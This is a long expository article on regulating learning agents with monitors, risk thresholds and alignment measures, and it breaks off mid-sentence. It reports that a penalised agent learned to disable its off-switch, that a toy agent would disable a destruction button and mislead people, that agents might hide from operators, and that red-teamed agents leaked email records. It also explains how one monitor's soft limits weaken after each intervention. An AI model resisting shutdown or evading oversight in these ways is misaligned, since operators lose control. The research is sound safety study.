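# Regulating learning agents with environmental feedback and risk thresholds

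## The regulation loop, its parts and its vocabulary

In adaptive regulation of a learning agent, a regulator watches what the agent does, estimates how much harm its behaviour is likely to cause, and changes that behaviour when the estimate passes a limit. The agent can be any system that learns from data or experience how to choose actions, such as a delivery robot, a trading program, or a language model that sends email on someone's behalf. The regulator may be software, a human supervisor, a team inside a company, or a public authority. Control engineers have long built loops like this, and a thermostat is the usual simple example. A learning agent is harder to regulate because it keeps changing, partly in reaction to the regulator.

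A toy example will illustrate the mathematics. A delivery robot can take either of two routes. The fast route earns it a reward of 10 per trip and produces 4 incidents per 100 trips. The slow route earns it 6 per trip and produces 0.5 incidents per 100 trips. The robot's operator will tolerate up to 1 incident per 100 trips.

### The agent as a decision process

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as five objects:

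$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, meaning descriptions of the current situation; the robot's state might hold its position, its battery charge and how crowded the pavement is. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here the two routes. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent learns to earn. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, so that the agent's total from time $t$ onward, its return, is

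$$G_t = \sum_{i \geq 1} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i},$$

where $R_{t+i}$ is the $i$-th reward after time $t$. The next reward counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step after that and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps after. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing: the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Learning shifts those probabilities toward actions that lead to higher returns.

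Two assumptions in this model matter for regulation. The first, the Markov assumption, is that the present state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. Bista's counterexample is a robot that observes only its current camera image. Two images can be identical even though the robot is moving at different speeds, so the same action can lead to different places. A regulator observing the robot from outside has the same problem if the state leaves out school hours. The robot's incident rate on one street then jumps at half past three, and nothing in the model accounts for it. The standard model also assumes that $p$ and $r$ stay the same over time. Bista warns that user behaviour, traffic, weather and adversaries can break that assumption in real systems.

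None of the five objects represents harm. If the designer subtracts harm from the reward, a large enough delivery bonus outweighs the penalty for an incident. The designer can instead record how bad an outcome is in a separate number, the cost $c(s,a)$, which some papers call loss. The next section takes up the hard question of what deserves a cost. For the robot, an incident has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

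Risk is a summary of possible costs. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define it as the expected loss,

$$R = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\, p(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes, $L(\omega)$ is the harm in each and $p(\omega)$ its probability. By this measure the fast route carries a risk of 0.04 per trip and the slow route 0.005, and the operator's limit, the risk threshold, is 0.01. An average is only one possible summary. A hundred scratched car doors and one broken leg can come to the same average, and a regulator who cares about the difference will track the chance of exceeding some level of harm, or the average over the worst cases. Note also that $p(\omega)$ depends on the streets as much as on the robot. The same system can carry quite different risks in two cities.

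### Once around the loop

Suppose the operator's fleet makes 400 trips in a week under its current policy. The environment responds with delivered parcels and nine trips that end in an incident. The regulator learns of seven of them through complaints and sensor records. This evidence about the effects of the agent's actions is the environmental feedback, and it is rarely complete. The monitor, the part of the regulator that turns signals into a risk estimate or an alarm, divides 7 by 400 and gets 1.75 incidents per 100 trips. This exceeds the threshold of 1, so the regulator has to act, and it bars the robots from the fast route in the afternoons. The next week's trips come from a different policy, so the figure of 1.75 no longer describes the fleet, and the regulator must monitor new trips to find out whether the change worked.

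In symbols, with $\pi_t$ for the policy in round $t$, $\hat{R}_t$ for the estimated risk and $B$ for the threshold:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{revise}(\pi_t) & \text{if } \hat{R}_t > B \\ \pi_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lower line is optimistic because a learning agent will often have changed on its own by the next round. It adjusts to reward after each trip, while the regulator tracks cost weekly. The estimate can also be wrong, causing either a false alarm (an alarm when the behaviour was safe) or a missed detection (no alarm when it was unsafe).

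Banerjee and Raju built *CENTRY* as a complete loop of this kind. It predicts how the agent and its environment should interact, measures the surprise when they interact differently, and attributes that surprise to hidden risk levels in the agent's data, hardware and model. It then adjusts how much the agent uses of each to bring total risk back within a budget. The support for the design consists of mathematical guarantees that hold under explicit assumptions and an illustrative example. Banerjee and Raju also make the useful criticism that earlier monitors of deployed systems detect when risk has crossed a threshold but don't trigger a revision, which leaves the loop open.

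### Where a revision can act

The developer can revise the trained policy itself by retraining the robot until it picks the fast route less often. That changes the robot's underlying tendency, but it takes time and can disturb behaviour that was fine before.

Stopping single actions is quicker. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that use software tools, which intercepts every tool call before it runs. If the call breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the permitted list, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent the rule. If the call would push a running total past a behavioural threshold, the monitor only holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value, to avoid interrupting repeatedly at the same level of activity. Five such interventions multiply the threshold by about 7.6, so these soft limits slow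 the agent more than they cap its activity.

The running totals are there because harmless steps can add up to a harmful whole. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) gives the case of a string of small transfers, each below a regulatory threshold, that together constitute fraud. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, deal with this by judging each proposed step together with the path that led to it. Their rule takes in the agent's identity, the steps so far, the next step and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability of violation. (They call such a rule a "policy". It is a compliance rule, and has nothing to do with the agent's own policy $\pi$.)

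Many agents also contain a number that sets how cautious they are, such as how confident the robot must be that a crossing is clear before it moves. A regulator can adjust this number after a week of poor results without changing the rest of the policy.

Another way to regulate an agent is to control its permissions and resources. For agents with physical bodies, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a layer between the agent's intention and its execution that admits or refuses capabilities, interrupts the agent when anomalies occur, rolls back and lets a human override. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on finance, sorts agents into levels of autonomy. It reserves the "Autonomous" level, where the only checks are audits after the fact and reviews of exceptions, for well-understood domains with little potential for catastrophe. Moving an agent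 down a level limits the effects of its bad choices but doesn't make them less frequent.

The remaining factor is the pace of deployment. Ten robots on the fast route, each making ten trips a day, cause about 4 incidents a day, and a thousand robots cause about 400. Holding the fleet at ten gives the operator time to learn, but it doesn't make those ten robots any safer for the pedestrians who meet them.

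### Why a fixed rule or a single test may not be enough

Both of the obvious alternatives to a loop take fewer resources, and sometimes they are the right choice. A fixed rule such as "never take the fast route" needs no monitor and no estimate. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956) contrasted the tortoise, whose shell blocks blows passively, with the unarmoured fencer, who has to watch the opponent and parry. A fixed rule is like the shell in that it protects against the dangers its designer had in mind. But if roadworks push traffic onto the slow route and its incident rate climbs from 0.5 to 3 per 100 trips, the robot can obey the rule and still have incidents at three times the limit.

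A test before release measures one policy in one setting, and either can change afterwards. The agent may keep learning or receive a software update, and the operator may give it heavier parcels or a new district. Kaptein and colleagues add that the behaviour of agents built on language models varies from run to run and depends on the path already taken, so nobody can fully govern it at design time. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* goes further and asserts that assurance from training "does not survive deployment incentives", which seems too strong as a general claim. If the developer freezes an agent at release and its surroundings are stable, a good test stays informative for a long time, and a loop adds expense but little benefit.

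*Governing What You Cannot Observe* cites a two-week exercise in which testers tried to provoke failures in language-model agents running in a live laboratory environment. They documented eleven cases, including agents that disclosed 124 email records in response to unauthorised requests. This is good evidence that live agents fail in ways that ordinary permissions and logging do not prevent, but weaker evidence for the loop in particular, because the failures may not have come from any change after approval.

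The regulation loop still needs fixed limits, because it relies on incidents to improve and some incidents are too serious to allow even once. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* therefore treats matters such as access to payments and the right to take irreversible actions as hard gates, which low risk elsewhere cannot offset.

### Where the ideas come from

Ashby reduced regulation to a game on a table. A disturbance picks a row; the regulator, having seen the row, picks a column; the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator must then move to a new column for every new row, and with nine rows and three columns it runs out after three. At least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes have to occur. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the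 outcomes, measured in logarithms, then

$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R.$$

When the conditions of the law of requisite variety hold, a regulator that can only "carry on" or "switch off" can at best halve the number of different outcomes.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that this is a limited tautology, and that designers who take it for an empirical truth may overlook good options. Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, point to a bacterium with just two actions, more random movement or less, that copes with a complicated world of foods and poisons. Ashby had already granted a fair amount of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and he gave a second version for tables in which one response has the same result against $k$ different disturbances:

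$$V_O \geq V_D - \log k - V_R.$$

For a delivery robot that simply stops, $k$ is large, since stopping works about equally well for a child, a dog and a rolling football. A designated safe default like this is called a baseline action, and it lets a regulator with few moves do much better than the plain law would suggest. The arithmetic holds, but how large $k$ is for a given agent in a given place is an empirical question.

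The other famous result comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which has a more memorable title but a weaker proof. The paper measures a regulator's success by how low the entropy of the outcomes is. Entropy is a measure of scatter that is zero when the same outcome occurs every time. A robot that crashed on every trip would therefore get the best possible score, so the measure needs a separate judgement of which outcomes are good. The paper proves that the simplest of the best regulators choose their response as a function of the system's state. Suppose that in the same state a regulator sometimes responds in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not the best. Any randomness left in a best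 regulator therefore makes no difference to the outcome, and removing it leaves a single response for each state.

Most people mean far more by a model than a function of the state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator that merely copies its input would qualify, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) likewise finds the definition so permissive that it covers systems with no internal model at all. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader theorem by changing the meaning of "model". It shows that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial.

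Wentworth's own repair is the most relevant here. If information arrives in stages, storing it uses resources, and later information can determine which of many decisions the regulator faces, then an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must keep information equivalent to its probabilities over the system's states. A monitor that keeps incident records for decisions nobody can yet foresee is in roughly that position, although a company's safety team may not be optimal.

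Some remarks in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper have held up better than the claim in its title. They noted that a regulator needs a time-varying model when the system's statistics drift, as a learning agent's normally do. They also distinguished regulation by error from regulation by cause. A centre in a cow's brain generates more heat only after the blood has cooled (regulation by error), while nerves in the skin detect cold air early enough to prevent the cooling (regulation by cause). Regulation by error alone always leaves some variation in the outcomes. A regulator that waits for incident reports works by error, so it has good reason to collect near misses and other early signs.

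The constrained form of the decision problem grew up largely around telecommunications. Eitan Altman, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, explains that older telephone networks carried calls with identical requirements, whereas newer networks carry traffic with different bounds on delay, loss and throughput, which makes it much harder to decide which calls to admit. Altman's constrained Markov decision processes give a single controller several objectives: it optimises one and keeps the others within stated limits. For the delivery robot, with expectations taken per trip, the problem is

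$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \leq 0.01.$$

Always taking the fast route puts the robot at four times the limit. If it always takes the slow route, it stays within the limit but leaves half of the allowance unused and gives up 4 units of reward per trip. The task is to find the policy that earns the most within the limit, which is fairly easy once violations carry a penalty. The operator's problem is harder because the figures 4 and 0.5 are not known in advance. The regulator has to estimate them from incident reports while the robot keeps learning and the streets keep changing.

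## What a measure of human-aligned outcomes must capture

The operator of the delivery robots counts incidents and compares the count with a limit of 1 per 100 trips. A low count does not necessarily mean that people are well served. A regulator reduces what it measures, but if the cost signal leaves out something people care about, the agent can get worse in that respect for years without crossing the threshold. A plain incident count leaves out the severity of the harm, who bears it, effects that come late or build up slowly, the options and control that people lose, and any change the agent causes in what they want.

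### Severity, and who bears the harm

Suppose the developer retrains the robots and incidents fall from 4 per 100 trips to 0.8. Most of the old incidents were scratched car doors, but most of the new ones are collisions with pedestrians, because the retrained robots keep away from parked cars by driving closer to people. The pavement is now more dangerous, even though the fleet meets its limit.

Scoring each incident by severity, perhaps 1 for a scratch and 500 for a broken leg, and averaging the scores helps, but the average still hides how widely outcomes vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes three bets that hardly anyone would treat as interchangeable, although each has an expected value of 4.5. One is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. Another is a coin flip that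 wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The last is a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million and a loss of 1 otherwise.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, builds the spread into the definition of alignment, which becomes a property of the whole distribution of outcomes that a policy produces. A simulator draws many possible worlds, rare ones included, along with many settings of the uncertain human values, and runs the policy in each. The policy is admissible if, for example,

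$$\hat{p}_{\text{viol}} \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{L}_{\text{worst}} \leq \kappa,$$

where $\hat{p}_{\text{viol}}$ is the share of runs that break a constraint and $\hat{L}_{\text{worst}}$ is the average loss over the worst runs. Expected benefit decides only between policies that pass both tests. The second test would catch the retrained robots, provided that the simulator produces collisions with pedestrians, and a simulator built from records of scratched doors may not. Duffey leaves $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ to the institution in charge, and accepts that choosing them is a value judgement.

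Averages over people fail in a similar way. If the fleet has 1 incident in 900 trips in one district and 8 incidents in 100 trips in another, its overall rate is 0.9 incidents per 100 trips. That is within the limit of 1 per 100, but the second district's rate is eight times the limit.

The same fault appears in a more ambitious measure. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, try to score how well a norm, meaning a rule of behaviour such as "always drive slowly", serves a human value such as safety. A norm changes which transitions between states can happen. For each transition, a number between −1 and 1 records how much better or worse the new state is than the old one, for a given person and value. The score averages these changes along each path the world could take, and then over all the paths:

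$$D_{n,v} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \frac{1}{|p|} \sum_{d=1}^{|p|} \Delta_v(p_d)$$

Here $P$ is the set of paths possible under norm $n$, $|p|$ is the length of path $p$, and $\Delta_v(p_d)$ is the preference change at its $d$-th step. In Barez and Torr's example, a car can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under "always drive slowly", the car stays safe, so the preference never changes and the score is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the preference falls by 0.2 when the car becomes unsafe and by another 0.4 when it crashes. The average over four possible paths is about −0.22, so the measure correctly ranks the slow norm higher on safety.

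Because the formula measures changes, a car that starts out wrecked and stays wrecked also scores 0. Because it divides by the length of the path, a crash followed by 98 uneventful steps scores −0.6/100, or −0.006. It also gives improbable paths the same weight as common ones, a simplification that Barez and Torr acknowledge. For a population, it averages over people, so the result is slightly positive if 99 residents gain 0.01 each and one loses 0.9. Barez and Torr present the formalism as an empirically untested starting point, and they say that choosing between utilitarian and egalitarian ways of combining people's scores is an open problem.

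### Harm that comes late or adds up

Recommender systems are the standard example of delayed harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender whose clickbait raises a user's engagement today but later leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. The system always chooses clickbait when it looks only one step ahead, and stops when it has a longer horizon. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon helps only if the damage eventually appears in the signal the system optimizes.

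Some harms don't show up in the record of any single action. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a market entered by many agents that are far more risk-tolerant than the average person. These agents may drive up prices, and cautious people may then have to take risks they consider reckless, much as a careful driver has to speed up when surrounding traffic is 20 miles an hour over the limit. Because every trade could be lawful and acceptable to the agent's user, detecting the harm requires measuring the market as well as the trades.

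### Lost options and lost control

Suppose the robots crowd one district's pavements so badly that older residents stop going out. Incidents fall because there are fewer people to hit, and the district ranks as the safest in the city by incident count.

Attainable utility preservation is a well-known attempt to put a number on lost options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will sometimes specify the wrong reward and correct it later, which is no help if the agent has already broken the equipment. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue other goals, whatever they turn out to be. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares the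 action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Since the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide by $\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ and subtract the result, weighted by $\lambda$, from the ordinary reward. The agent then learns from the adjusted reward $R'$:

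$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)} \, \text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot could earn 10 under each of two auxiliary goals if it waits, but 4 under one and 11 under the other if it knocks down a gate. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20, so with the paper's default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the action's reward falls by 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent about to be switched off could preserve its abilities by hiding from the operator, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

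In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary functions were enough for agents trained this way to reach their goal without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to larger environments with a single random function, and the agent still avoided many side effects. This is encouraging because it means a measure can protect things that nobody thought to list.

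The basic version failed the test that matters most for a regulator, because the agent learned to disable its off-switch. In the grid where this happened, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. The penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and an agent that waits can still disable it on the next step. With an auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the measured difference is therefore only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. Turner and colleagues propose comparing the consequences several steps later, but that requires a model good enough to predict them. The penalty can also make the agent too cautious. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never enters the goal, because finishing the episode ends its chances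 at every auxiliary goal.

Another limitation, which *Be Considerate* (2021) brings out, is that the penalty protects the agent's own abilities. Residents who stay indoors may make little difference to what a robot can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure human abilities instead. For person $h$ and each possible goal $g$, $C_h^g$ is the discounted probability that the person attains the goal, given realistic assumptions about how people behave. Individual power and its total across people are

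$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \left(C_h^g\right)^{\zeta}, \qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $\zeta > 1$ favours reliable options and $\xi > 0$ sets the aversion to inequality. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Take $\xi = 1$ and two people with two sure options each. Each has 1 bit, and $P = 0$. If one of them loses all choice, $P$ falls below zero however much the other gains. At $\xi = 3$, it takes gains by at least eight others to make up for that loss. Under Barez and Torr's average, 99 tiny gains outweighed one large loss, and this formula is designed to prevent that.

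In Heitzig and Potham's toy models, an agent that pursues $P$ over time would ask for confirmation before irreversible steps and would usually let people pause it. It would also usually disable a button that destroys it, since destruction would permanently remove its help, and it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false expectations helped them to coordinate. People can therefore score well on power without fully controlling the agent. A regulator that wants a working off-switch should require one separately.

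### Changes in what people want

The measures so far take people's wishes as given, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues drop. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, which cover preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person judges events. The transition rule becomes $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

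In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which he currently rates at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's opinion at that time, the second step makes up for the loss on the first, and over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. A monitor that tracked his satisfaction would show a brief dip and then high satisfaction. Before conversion Bob would want the system never to show him such content, and afterwards he would want it always to, so no policy is best by both standards.

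Someone therefore has to decide which of a person's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Whose judgement counts | Why it appeals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The one living through the moment judges it | Rewards converting Bob |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The agent may do anything that wins the final verdict |
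| The person at the start | Later changes bring no direct reward | Locks in early views, and can still change the person |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives up on improving on that growth, and can still allow bad influence |
| The person at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Rules out influence by construction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
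| The person now, with the agent looking one step ahead | The agent cannot plan to change later preferences | Permits clickbait and weakens the agent |
| One privileged set of preferences | Works if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice, and the agent may still push the person away from it |
| Every self the person could become | No self ends up worse off than without the agent | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

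The third answer is less safe than it looks. Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. An assistant loyal to that first wish pushes him into the life, finds that he hates it, and keeps him there. The last answer is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

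where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the rule then picks one that no other qualifying policy beats for one self without losing for another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

A formula that takes in only preferences cannot distinguish manipulation from help, which is the most troubling problem for anyone designing a measure. The same numbers could describe Bob watching the conspiracy videos or doing a course of physiotherapy that he hates at first and later values. These are toy examples, but they assume full knowledge of what people want and how it changes, so real cases should be harder.

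Preferences also shift across whole societies, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what personal assistants might do to that process. A user holds values $V$, the assistant keeps a model $M$ of them, and social conditions favour values $E$, which drift over time. With the symbols changed to avoid clashes with others here, the model for a single user is

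$$\dot{V} = \rho\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \mu\,(V - M).$$

The assistant pulls the user toward its model with strength $\rho$, the user adapts to conditions $E$ at rate $w$, and the assistant learns at rate $\mu$. If $E$ moves at a steady velocity $v$, the user eventually trails $E$ by $\frac{\rho + \mu}{\mu w}\,v$, and the assistant's model trails the user by $v/\mu$. At the paper's default rates of $\mu = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the user lags 20 steps behind $E$ with no pull from the assistant, 40 with the default pull of 0.1, and 120 with a pull of 0.5. The assistant's model is 10 steps behind the user in all three cases. A regulator that measured agreement between the two would therefore detect no problem, and the user would have no reason to stop trusting the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

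They prove that, in this model, any increase in a constant pull increases the total error. That result owes a lot to the assumptions that the assistant drags people toward their past and that $E$ is where their values ought to go. Tomašev and colleagues say themselves that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Their remedy is to let the pull vary:

$$\dot{\rho} = -\eta\, \rho\, \lVert V - E \rVert^2 + \nu\,(\rho_0 - \rho)$$

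The pull weakens at a rate set by $\eta$ while the user is far from $E$, and returns toward its normal level $\rho_0$ at rate $\nu$. In a simulated social shock, a fixed pull of 0.8 kept the user stuck in outdated values, while the adaptive rule let them move away. The assistant also had to learn faster for a while, or its old model drew the user back. The rule depends on the distance between a person's values and the values that would suit the times, which a simulation can supply but regulators have no instrument to measure.

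### One combined score or several limits

Injuries, lost options and altered preferences have no natural common unit. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a single number, a scalar reward, is a sufficient basis for intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replied that an agent that receives its rewards separately can learn several policies and switch between them when priorities change, which an agent trained on one combined number cannot readily do. This is useful to a regulator that expects to revise its priorities.

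Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a sharper argument, about rules that no benefit should override. Their agent weighs the value of finishing a task, $u_T$, against the seriousness of the conduct at stake, $u_C$. In their worked example it puts the task first with probability

$$\sigma(2.18\,u_T - 2.98\,u_C), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The two weights are the best fit to a simulated public that never accepts a violation once $u_C$ reaches 2. At $u_C = 2.5$, the formula gives a violation probability of 0.1% when the task is worth 0.25, 29% when it is worth 3, and over 99% when it is worth 6. An assistant of this kind will almost certainly share a confidential document if the request is urgent enough. If the task is given no weight, its value no longer raises the probability of a violation, but the agent then never chooses the task more than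 half the time, even when people nearly always want it done.

This is a stronger objection to fixed weights than to single scores. Brennan and colleagues show that a policy can learn the right trade-off for each situation and still use one score per action. But a regulator that publishes one formula for all situations is using fixed weights, so the objection applies fully.

Separate limits also have problems. Heitzig and Potham note that a rule against any fall in human power could leave the agent with nothing it may do. Brennan and colleagues find that a hard prohibition can prevent a violation that would end a deployment, but a mistaken prohibition can be harmful, and later experience cannot undo it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends keeping the objectives separate and looking for policies on the Pareto frontier, where no objective can improve without harm to another.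 Very different policies can be on that frontier. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot is on it, since it could deliver more only by risking incidents, and so is one that always takes the fast route, so someone still has to set limits. Duffey's ordering, which applies limits first and then uses a score to choose among the remaining policies, seems the best of these arrangements as long as the list of limits is short.

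### Whose attitude to risk should govern

People who agree on every cost and probability can still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. Given a choice between a certain table at a dull restaurant and a 50% chance of a table at one more than twice as good, some diners will take the chance and others will book the dull restaurant. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three views of which attitude to risk an agent should take when acting for someone. On the deferential view, it adopts the user's own attitude. On the required view, an outside standard determines the attitude. On the permissive view, it may adopt any reasonable attitude, which could be the developer's.

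How much risk an agent should take depends largely on what it is for. An assistant that writes and negotiates in someone's name is a proxy, and it represents that person badly if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. Other agents are more like investment funds, where experts decide which few standard versions to offer and customers choose among them. In one set of hypothetical portfolios that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, the conservative version returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive version returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%.

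When a user's attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver can make everyone late by having the belts repaired without asking permission, but needs everyone's permission to set off with them broken. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts exposure to loss as a harm but ignores the harm of missing a good opportunity. An adviser who is too timid also deprives the client of something, and treating that as the lesser wrong already assumes an aversion to risk.

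The objection is strongest when the same person would receive both the gains and the losses, and much weaker when outsiders could be harmed. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who is very averse to being late, whose car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. By deferring to the passenger's caution about lateness, the car endangers everyone else. A regulator can reasonably let users choose how much of their own money or time to risk, but Buchak's default is easier to defend for bystanders, who did not choose the robot.

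### Measures based on rights, norms or legitimacy

If an agent can alter people's preferences, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it has served them well, which is a reason to measure how it treats them as well as how they feel afterwards. In a test case from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins. The client never agreed to the bet, so a measure based on rights counts it against the adviser, while a measure based on results does not.

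Such measures are also harder for the agent to shift by persuasion. Bob's later enthusiasm does not change whether he knew what the system was doing or whether he could refuse. These facts could distinguish the physiotherapist from the conspiracy feed where preferences alone could not. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people need to know what agents did on their behalf, and why, before they can tell whether they would have assented. They treat that knowledge as a requirement of legitimate authority. Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights to defend a formula in which one person's last remaining choice can outweigh gains to several others.

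Heitzig and Potham chose a measure based on possible goals partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile and takes a deep understanding of meaning to apply. Norms taken from current practice include its faults, and Brennan and colleagues warn that a badly designed environment can train an agent to behave badly as effectively as a good one trains it to behave well. An agent can also respect rights but serve people poorly, as when a robot asks permission at every corner and delivers nothing. Rights and norms are therefore better suited to setting limits than to ranking the policies that stay within them.

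### What a regulator can steer by

To be useful for regulation, a measure must also give readings early enough for the regulator to act on them, and those readings must change when the regulator acts. For example, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation, but it has to observe a loss after every action.

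A more complete measure is harder to apply, partly because severe harm is rare. If a robot breaks someone's leg once in 100,000 trips, a fleet making 400 trips a week will do so about once every five years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the policy several times. Lost options and altered preferences are hard to measure because they are defined by comparison with what would have happened without the agent, which nobody observes directly. The usual substitute is to leave some districts or users without the agent and compare them with the rest. Complaints arrive quickly and are easy to collect, but they come from the people whose expectations the agent may have changed.

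Broad measures also change little in response to the regulator's actions. A survey of residents' satisfaction with their neighbourhood would reflect injuries, crowding and walks people no longer take, but also rents, weather and bus cuts, so the effect of closing one street to robots would be hard to detect. Splitting the survey into ten narrow indicators, each with its own limit, makes it easier to see what went wrong. But if each indicator gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks, independently of the others, about 40% of weeks will have at least one false alarm.

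A practical compromise is to combine weekly and yearly measures. Each week the operator could track injuries and near misses by district. These numbers should respond to a revision within days. Once a year it could count how many people still walk on the robots' streets, interview some who have stopped, and compare the results with districts that have no robots. The yearly review is too slow to guide routine changes to the fleet, but it can show when the weekly numbers have stopped reflecting how people are faring. Until a review detects this, the agent can lower the weekly numbers without helping anyone.

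## Estimating risk from delayed and partial feedback

Seven reported incidents in a week of 400 trips put the robot fleet over its limit, but they are weaker evidence of excessive risk than they seem. Even if the true rate of reported incidents were exactly 1 per 100 trips, about 11% of such weeks would have seven or more reports by chance. The operator also never hears of some incidents, hears of others months late, and can reach opposite conclusions from the same incidents depending on how it summarizes them.

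### Three summaries of risk

Write $C$ for the cost of one trip. The expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]$, is the average. The probability of exceeding a limit $\ell$ is $\Pr(C > \ell)$. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst cases, where a parameter $\beta$ sets how many cases count: at $\beta = 0.999$, the worst 0.1%. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, work with this formula for it:

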